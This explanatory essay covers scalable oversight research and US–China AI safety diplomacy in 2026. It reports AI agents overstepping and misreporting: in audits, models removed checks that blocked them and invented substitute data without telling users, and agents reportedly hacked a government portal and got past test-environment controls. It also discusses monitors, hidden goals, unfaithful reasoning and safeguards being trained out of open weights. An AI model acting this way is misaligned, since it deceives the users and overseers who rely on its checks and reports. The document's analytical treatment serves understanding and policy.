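In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested its system AlphaProof on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. People first translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. An overseer could trust AlphaProof's proofs without following the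 search that produced them.

An older experiment shows how well proofs protect ordinary software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through several compilers, which translate code into instructions for the processor. If two compilers produced different results, at least one was usually wrong. The tests exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. A machine-checked proof covers the core of one compiler, CompCert. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong translation in that core, though they did find errors in parts that the proof did not cover.

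A proof that a system meets its specification is only useful if the specification captures what people want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes verification (whether people built the system correctly) from validation (whether they built the right system). An engineer can state in mathematics that a program must never read another customer's file, but nobody has managed to define honesty or the long-term interests of a province that way. Proving things about a large model itself is also far beyond current methods, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no engineer wrote.

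Formal verification is still very promising for checking what a model produces. A company could require a model that writes security software to supply a proof with every program, and reject any program whose proof fails. This would limit the model to properties that people can define, which is a real drawback, but within those limits its superior skill would no longer make it harder to oversee.

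### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare one overseer with one stronger system. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of success changes with the size of the gap. They treated oversight as a game between two players and rated each with an Elo score, the system that chess uses. In its standard form, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

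P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

so a player who is 400 points behind can expect about 9 per cent.

A model's rating in an oversight game is distinct from its general ability and rises with it only within a middle range. The rating stays flat when a model too weak to play the game improves slightly, or when a very strong model that has already learned everything useful improves further. Between these plateaus, the rating rises roughly in a straight line as general ability increases. The line can be steeper for the system under oversight than for the overseer, in which case the overseer's rating rises more slowly even if both gain general ability at the same pace.

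Engels and colleagues first checked this model on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles, then applied it to four games between language models. Their paper also examines nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for an even stronger one. They estimated the following success rates for nested oversight at a gap of 400 points in general ability.

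| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5 per cent |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | 9.4 per cent |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They depend on the rules of the games, so they don't measure the odds of controlling a real superintelligence. They show that an overseer who does fairly well in one setting can do very badly in another. The low figure for backdoors is especially worrying because the case that AI exceeds humans is already strong in software.

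Adding levels helps only up to a point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single check across the whole gap succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Four smaller steps that each succeed 85 per cent of the time would all succeed 52 per cent of the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Eight steps at 90 per cent each would all succeed only 43 per cent of the time, so an engineer would choose four. The calculation assumes that every step must succeed, which is realistic if one untrustworthy model could approve all its successors.

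*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* puts a mathematical guarantee on oversight while an agent is working. It combines techniques that make agents cautious with conformal methods, which are statistical methods that set thresholds from past cases. For example, an engineer could collect 99 harmful actions and record the suspicion score that a monitor gave each one. If she then stops every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest, the next harmful action has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through. The basic guarantee holds only if the new action comes from the same kind of source as the old ones. A more capable model may well behave in new ways, so she would have to collect new cases for it, and somebody would have to recognise which were harmful.

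### Three Chinese proposals

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI, published a paper with colleagues in 2021 on technical countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. The Chinese title uses 强人工智能, "strong AI", which almost certainly means something more than a versatile chatbot. The paper traces the risks to models that people cannot interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to an autonomous consciousness that people might be unable to control. It proposes assessing a system's ability, motivation and behaviour.

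During research, engineers would improve theoretical verification, build interpretable models and place strict limits on a system's basic values. During use, they would guard against human misuse, select the system's motivations and give it human values. The paper proposes a strategy and reports no experiments. It usefully separates ability from motivation, since a system with a harmless record may only have lacked the ability to do harm. But Gao and his colleagues offer no way to measure motivation.

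Later work suggests that engineers can sometimes detect a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The result supports giving evaluators access to weights and training data, although a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

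*Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should keep pace with capability and proposes three layers of work to apply this principle. Engineers would first train a model to follow human values approximately, then make its reasoning open to inspection and correction while it runs. Finally, they would build models that can reflect on their own conduct and consider what would have happened if they had acted differently.

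The laboratory tested part of this with SafeWork-R1, a model it released in 2025 and trained with several automatic checkers for safety, values and knowledge. It reports that the model scored on average 46.54 per cent better on safety benchmarks than the Alibaba model it was built on, with no loss of general ability. This is good evidence that safety training need not make a model less useful, but much weaker evidence about oversight, because the people who wrote the benchmarks knew what a safe answer looked like. Researchers are still working on how to make reflection remain reliable in a superhuman model.

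The 45-degree line has a more basic problem as a rule for deciding when to slow down, which is that capability and safety have no common unit. If a developer measures capability by the length of tasks a model can finish and safety by the share of dangerous requests it refuses, the developer can draw almost any angle by rescaling the graph. The principle would be useful to engineers if it specified which test result must accompany each ability. The laboratory's red and yellow lines are a step in that direction.

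Zeng Yi and his colleagues have moved furthest from the usual methods. Superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, was already an active research area in China, and Concordia AI reported papers on it in early 2025. In *Redefining Superalignment*, published that April, Zeng's group argued that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training may prove inadequate for superintelligence. They proposed "co-alignment", in which humans and AI adapt to each other and jointly shape the values of a shared society.

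People would keep the ultimate decision, with help from automatic evaluation and correction that they can interpret. Engineers would also try to give the system self-awareness, self-reflection and empathy, so that it worked out what people wanted and cared about their well-being without a reward for each good act. Zeng's group has tested parts of this in simple simulated worlds, where small agents, which are nowhere near superintelligence, can interrupt their own tasks to help others.

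Zeng has good reason to look beyond external supervision, because a system that meant well would be much safer when people cannot judge its work. But people would still have to judge whether its empathy was real or only a convincing performance, which again requires a weaker overseer to assess a stronger system. Mutual adaptation also makes failure harder to recognise. If years of talking to a persuasive AI change people's values, they may report that they are perfectly aligned with it.

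### What the Framework asks of developers

TC260's Safety Framework 3.0 lists poor alignment and poor interpretability among the inherent risks. TC260 warns that insufficient alignment during training can prevent a model from effectively internalising safety rules. It also warns that opaque reasoning makes outputs hard to predict and explain, and makes faults hard to repair and to trace to whoever is responsible. Version 1.0 had already asked developers to keep improving explainability and to clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and outputs. According to a summary by CCTV News (央视新闻), the new version expects companies to build safety requirements into every stage from design to withdrawal.

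TC260's data risks include bad training caused by annotators who lack the necessary ability, incomplete rules and labelling errors. The first cause comes close to the central problem of scalable oversight. A company can usually hire better annotators, but not in a field where the model exceeds the best humans. There, it would need critique, debate or proofs to support the annotators it has.

For ordinary products, today's methods can deliver much of what the Framework calls for. Developers can correct bad labels, have a second model criticise answers, and keep records that connect an output to a model version and its training data. Those records help to establish who is responsible even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning.

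Showing that a model has internalised a safety rule is much harder, because a model that follows the rule only in familiar situations can give the same answers in a test. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes how OpenAI combines standard tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to security notifications too and disabled an alert, so it followed the instruction in a way the user is unlikely to have wanted. In the audits, models also removed checks that blocked them and made up substitute data without telling the user.

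These audits find problems but do not show how often those problems occur in normal use. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI also cautions that the reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough to trust the next, more capable one. A Chinese developer that met the Framework's aims on alignment this year would therefore have to make the case again for its next model.

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, but these explanations are not always accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. DeepSeek's R1 mentioned the hint in 39 per cent of those cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25 per cent. A developer could give a regulator R1's written reasoning as a clear explanation of its output, but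 that reasoning would often omit what determined the answer.

A realistic version of the Framework's demand would require several kinds of evidence. A developer could show how its model behaves, test whether the model's written reasoning matches what influences its answers, and let outside researchers search its internal workings for hidden goals. None of this would prove that the model had internalised anything, but each result could expose a false claim that it had.

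### Research priorities in 2026

Chinese and foreign researchers largely agree on what to study next. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their personal capacities to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Its steering committee included Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and its contributors included staff of CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

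Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, even in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. One priority is therefore to find out whether the supervising models are trustworthy. Developers already use nested oversight in their daily work, and the calculations by Engels and colleagues are a reason to measure each level's success rate before adding another level.

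The Consensus also calls for models' written reasoning to stay honest and readable, and for evaluations that remain valid when a model can detect it is being tested. It calls for secure access for independent evaluators and research on checking agents with AI that cannot act by itself. For more routine testing, it recommends that evaluators document how they configured a system, because the same model can perform very differently with other tools or a longer memory.

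Most of this research depends little on where it is done. A laboratory in Shanghai could repeat the hint experiment on its own models in a few weeks, or plant a fault in a program and record how often a weaker model finds it. Experiments are harder when nobody knows the correct answer. In those cases, researchers can have weak overseers judge a problem whose answer will become known later, such as an engineering forecast for the following year, and check the judgments then.

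## Open weights, the pace of development and agreements between states

Better ways of judging a model's work help only people who still control the model. A developer that publishes the weights leaves later decisions about permissions, monitoring and shutdown to whoever downloads them. National borders also limit oversight. Australian regulators do not supervise OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Oversight inside one company or country can be enough for a system that stays there, but a capable model may leave because its developer publishes it or because it breaks out.

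### Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Developers build some safeguards into the weights, for example by training a model to refuse requests for malware. Anyone who has the weights can continue the training, and a fairly small set of examples in which the model complies is often enough to remove the refusals. Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, such as a filter that reads each request or a log of each customer's activity. Anyone who runs a copy on their own machines can leave these out.

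Removing dangerous material from the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard, because the model doesn't learn the skill in the first place. A user would have to train the model on the missing material, which takes data and expertise. This works better for biology than for software. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but the code that teaches a model to program well also teaches it to find security flaws.

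| Safeguard | What happens after release |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Users can train it away |
| Filters, logs and account bans on the developer's servers | They do not apply to downloaded copies |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | It helps until someone teaches the model the material |
| Permissions and an off switch on the operator's machines | They still work for an operator who wants them |
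| A corrected version of the model | Users can keep the old one |
| Repairs to the software that an attacker would target | They work against every model |

The size of a model also limits who can use it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as ten Nvidia H200 chips hold. Few hobbyists own that much hardware. A criminal group could rent it, but cloud companies can check who rents large amounts of computing power, even when the developer has published the weights. This check will weaken if smaller models reach the same ability.

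### The case for openness and the case against it

Chinese developers justify open weights partly on security grounds. Security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reports, and Hugging Face did this with a Chinese model after the July break-in. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to send patients' records abroad or worry that a foreign company will cut it off. A free model may be the only strong one that poorer countries can afford to adapt.

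Inspection is the least straightforward of these benefits, because the weights are a very long list of numbers that is hard to interpret. Access to them still helps a good deal, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with a planted goal.

Openness also brings prestige. Chen and Gu present Kimi K3, which they call the world's largest open-source model, as evidence of China's growing strength in AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes open-source AI as a way for Beijing to court the rest of the world.

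The case against open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. TC260 concedes both points in its latest Framework. British researchers found that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, could get past the controls of a test environment.

Attackers and defenders also get an open model on the same day, but defenders need longer to use it. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a hospital may take months to repair all its machines. Giving defenders access first would preserve much of the security benefit and reduce the danger. Early access would not help if the model could still cause great harm after the repairs.

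In July 2026 Beijing seemed to be reconsidering its support for openness. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, and that they might keep some future models from the public or allow them only within China. Beijing does not seem to have announced such a rule since. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that summer, and state media celebrated the release.

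A limit on overseas access would not work for a model with open weights, because nobody can confine a published file to one country. Regulators would have to tell the developer to keep the weights private. That would deny the model to foreign attackers but would not make it easier to control inside China.

Commercial pressure may close some models first. One writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk observed that Chinese developers had already begun to withhold weights to make money. He also argued that the state's gains from openness are spread thinly, while the harm falls on security services that do not want to share hacking tools. Three of the newsletter's writers thought a staged release was at least as likely as any other outcome for a Chinese model as strong as Mythos, and a fourth expected secrecy. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in the autumn modestly supports the majority view.

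### Does control require slowing down?

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed may still be unable to control the model. Some American researchers and executives conclude that development has to slow down. Their argument has six premises, some stronger than others.

1. Systems that exceed people in dangerous areas will arrive soon. For finding software flaws the case is already good. For general superintelligence it rests on forecasts. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks there is a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), but there are no past cases against which to check such a figure.
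2. People cannot yet oversee such systems reliably. The experiments on debate and nested oversight support this. In April, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng Yi said that scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, as MIRI records.
3. A failure could be impossible to reverse. This is true if a system has copied itself to unknown machines. It is less likely if the system runs in one data centre and the operator can cut the power.
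4. Oversight will not catch up at the present pace. Concordia AI's finding that loss-of-control safety had stagnated is evidence for this. On the other side, stronger models also write better proofs and find more faults in other models' work, so some methods of oversight improve with capability.
5. Developers would use the extra time to improve oversight. They might spend it on new products instead. Safety researchers also need strong models to study, so a delay in building larger models would help them more than a ban on experiments.
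6. Nobody less careful would use the delay to take the lead. Washington and Beijing each suspect that the other would.

If all six premises are true, developers should delay their most capable systems. Nobody would have to use less AI, and China could pursue its AI+ targets with the models it has. But people who accept the early premises don't always accept the conclusion. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called for a change from the "default path". The call to pause advanced development came from Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress who reposted his essay.

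The size of the American lead matters most for the sixth premise. In September, Trump put it at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while researchers at Chinese laboratories speak of months or more. If two countries develop at the same pace and the one that is 12 months ahead halves its pace while the other maintains its own, the follower catches up after 24 months, or after 12 if the leader stops. If the lead is six months, the follower catches up after 12 months or six, respectively.

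These figures are based on the assumption that the follower can keep up its pace alone. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese teams are quick to copy a path once somebody has shown that it works. If he is right, an American slowdown would give Chinese teams less to copy and slow them down too, so it would reduce the American lead by less than in the simple calculation.

Less demanding measures raise the problem much less. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter, and that it is unclear which side they would favour. That is plausible for safety tests and incident reports, but less so for a year's pause, which could use up a lead that may be about a year.

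A country that is behind has less reason to slow down. According to Mint, the people who build and regulate China's leading models do not think they have built anything like a nuclear weapon yet, and they will not slow down while America refines its own models. Some engineers see the apocalypse as a problem for whoever is ahead. Tang Jie of Z.AI told his staff in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. He also promised to spend heavily on "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions.

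If models become uncontrollable at a certain level of skill, a country six months behind would face the same danger six months later, perhaps with less preparation. A joint pause would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would probably want something in return for agreeing to one, such as access to chips.

Channel NewsAsia reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules mainly concerned content, and the delay was to deployment, but it shows that Beijing can make companies wait when it considers the reason good enough.

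### How Beijing answered the American proposals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development and for outside evaluators to work in the laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. According to Mint, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep its controls on chip exports. To Beijing, this looked like a proposal to slow China down whether or not the United States slowed down too.

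Global Times replied the next day that Amodei was following a "Cold War playbook", and that the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. On 14 September China Daily called the three executives' remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

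Much of this concerns motive, but an executive who hopes to hurt a competitor can still be right that nobody knows how to control the next model. China Daily had a stronger point when it said that a global safety framework without China would not be global, since a pause that leaves out Chinese laboratories conflicts with the sixth premise. Global Times argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so it did not deny the danger either.

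Guo was more conciliatory on 15 September. Asked about American researchers' warnings, he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. He said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. He did not say whether China would slow down if others did.

### What China proposes instead

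China's fullest proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of the 13 points in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are about spreading AI through data centres, shared data, industrial uses and help for developing countries. The tenth point, on safety, calls for risk tests, graded management, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. These measures are close to what Beijing was asking for at home.

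The Plan supports cross-border open-source communities and safety guidelines for them. It limits the open flow of technical resources to "non-sensitive" ones, a term it does not define. Beijing could therefore keep a dangerous model closed without contradicting its own proposal. The Plan also suggests platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. This would save companies from repeating tests, but a country that recognised a weak foreign test would miss the same risks the test missed.

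The Plan sets no capability level at which development should stop and gives nobody the power to inspect a laboratory. It is a programme for cooperation, and a country could support every point in it while training the largest model it can afford.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the institutional part of the programme. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2025 as a body that could set governance rules and make AI a public good, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials proposed basing it in Shanghai, and China's legislature has since ratified the founding agreement. But the organization could not bind most of the leading laboratories without the United States as a member.

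Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for international agreements, and the Action Plan supports a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Working through the UN would give a voice to countries that use AI but do not build it, any of which could be attacked by escaped agents, but it would be slow. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah reports.

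The United States has been forming smaller groups. In November it and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. Asked about the declaration on 16 November, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported. This objection is consistent with China's reply to Amodei, and China was outside the group in both cases.

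### Red lines from the scientists

Scientists from both countries have agreed on something more specific than either government has. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants endorsed five red lines:

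1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. None should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
5. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely to cross the other lines.

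Most of these lines limit what a system is able to do, even if it has never done it. That makes them strict, and it allows a tester to find a violation before any harm occurs. The July break-in at Hugging Face at least came close to crossing the fourth line. The first is harder to apply to open weights, because anyone who has downloaded the model could give the required approval, and the company that released it would have no say.

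Some of the wording is also open to dispute. For example, an agent that buys extra computing power to finish a task gains a little influence, and the second red line does not define how much is too much. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that governments could verify. The scientists spoke for themselves, so no company or ministry has to observe the red lines.

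### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but both governments announced it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials held an AI dialogue in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. In its fact sheet on the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The next exchange was to take place by November.

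*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The governments also differed over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". On 27 September the Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording but continued to say "artificial intelligence" in the same reply. Neither side meant only systems that far exceed people, so the name does not commit them to discussing such systems.

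The channel was the most practical result, though it was still little more than an intention. InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Trump also said that he would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to "open it up" while America was ahead.

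On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping decisions under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected.

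Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention guardrails. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

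After the trip, Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Beijing respects the American term |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To continue talking and jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
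| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Result of the Shenzhen meeting | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Not in the written statements |

The accounts do not contradict each other, and Trump may have used "guardrails" for what the Chinese side called coordination. The state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he thought the two countries could establish safeguards together. It also quoted Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, who thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump's statements fit that description well.

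The incident channel is the only new AI arrangement that both governments have announced so far. Their shared wish for human control is useful in diplomacy, but it doesn't set any rules for laboratories to follow.

### What an agreement would have to verify

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Even with good definitions, compliance would be very hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but the software that selects their targets may change overnight, and an officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds leaves the same record as one who thinks about each of them.

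Incident reports are easier. If a model escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and copied itself to servers in Oregon, a useful warning to the Americans would include which model it was, which addresses it had used and what it could do, so that they could block it and would not mistake it for a deliberate attack. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and how many hours they have to report one. They couldn't force each other to be honest, but the victim of an attack would often discover that the other side had failed to report it.

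Open weights make safety test results easier to check. American evaluators can download an open Chinese model and repeat its safety tests without Beijing's permission, and Chinese evaluators can do the same with open American models. They cannot do this with a closed model or one that a company uses only internally. Checking a promise about those models would require access to the laboratory, which neither government is likely to grant to its rival's evaluators. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable, though they too would need protection against pressure and theft.

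A limit on training would be the most ambitious kind of agreement. Inspectors would look first at chips and electricity, because the largest training runs need a great deal of both. But according to ChinaTalk, nobody has a reliable estimate of China's computing power. Satellite pictures can show a data centre, but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Inspectors would also need records of chip sales, visits to the buildings and some way to confirm what the chips had computed.

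Inspectors would not have to find every chip. If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips for three months, anyone who hid 10,000 chips of the same kind would need 30 months to train it, which would give inspectors more than two years to notice. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a quarter, the time would fall to seven and a half months. The permitted limits would therefore have to change as methods improved.

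American export licences leave a record of where some advanced chips went, which would help inspectors check compliance with an agreement. But export controls also encourage China to build its own chips, for which Washington has no such record. As China's chip industry becomes more successful, any agreement will depend more on Chinese cooperation.

### MIRI, CNAS and what China wants

Two American reports from the summer of 2026 differ on whether China would cooperate. In July, MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collected statements by Chinese leaders and scientists and presented them as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger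 that people ignore.

The collection shows that concern in China about controlling AI predates the incidents of 2026. But MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging, and several come from scientists such as Zeng Yi who cannot commit the state. A government also risks little by calling for rules that it does not expect its rival to accept.

In *Red Lines* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Daniel Remler sees Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to the United States. Remler, who previously led AI policy in an office of the State Department, describes two ways it can do harm. The Chinese Communist Party can use AI directly, for cyberattacks, censorship or military purposes. Chinese models can also spread abroad because they have open weights and low prices, bringing security flaws and Party ideology with them and making foreign users dependent.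 He cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on American models.

Remler regards China's AI governance as a means of political control, and its UN diplomacy as a way to gather support among developing countries and exclude non-governmental groups. The content rules are good evidence of political control, but his argument is less convincing for Chinese AI governance as a whole. To show what Beijing means by safety, he cites "challenges to existing social order" from version 2.0 of the Safety Framework, but that version also contains a warning that AI might compete with people for control. Version 3.0, which lists models that resist shutdown, came out three months after his report.

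The two views are more compatible than they look. A government can censor chatbots, arm itself with AI and still fear a system it cannot stop. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while considering each other a threat, and relied on verification because they did not trust each other.

Remler's recommendations would even help with an agreement. He wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published three assessments. American negotiators would learn from regular assessments what Chinese models can do, and Beijing could respond by publishing its own assessments of American models.

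The incident channel could soon provide better evidence of what China wants than either report. If a Chinese model escaped and Beijing warned Washington within hours, even though doing so embarrassed a leading company, MIRI's optimism would look much more reasonable. Washington would have to be equally prompt about an American model, and in July Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack by OpenAI's agents.
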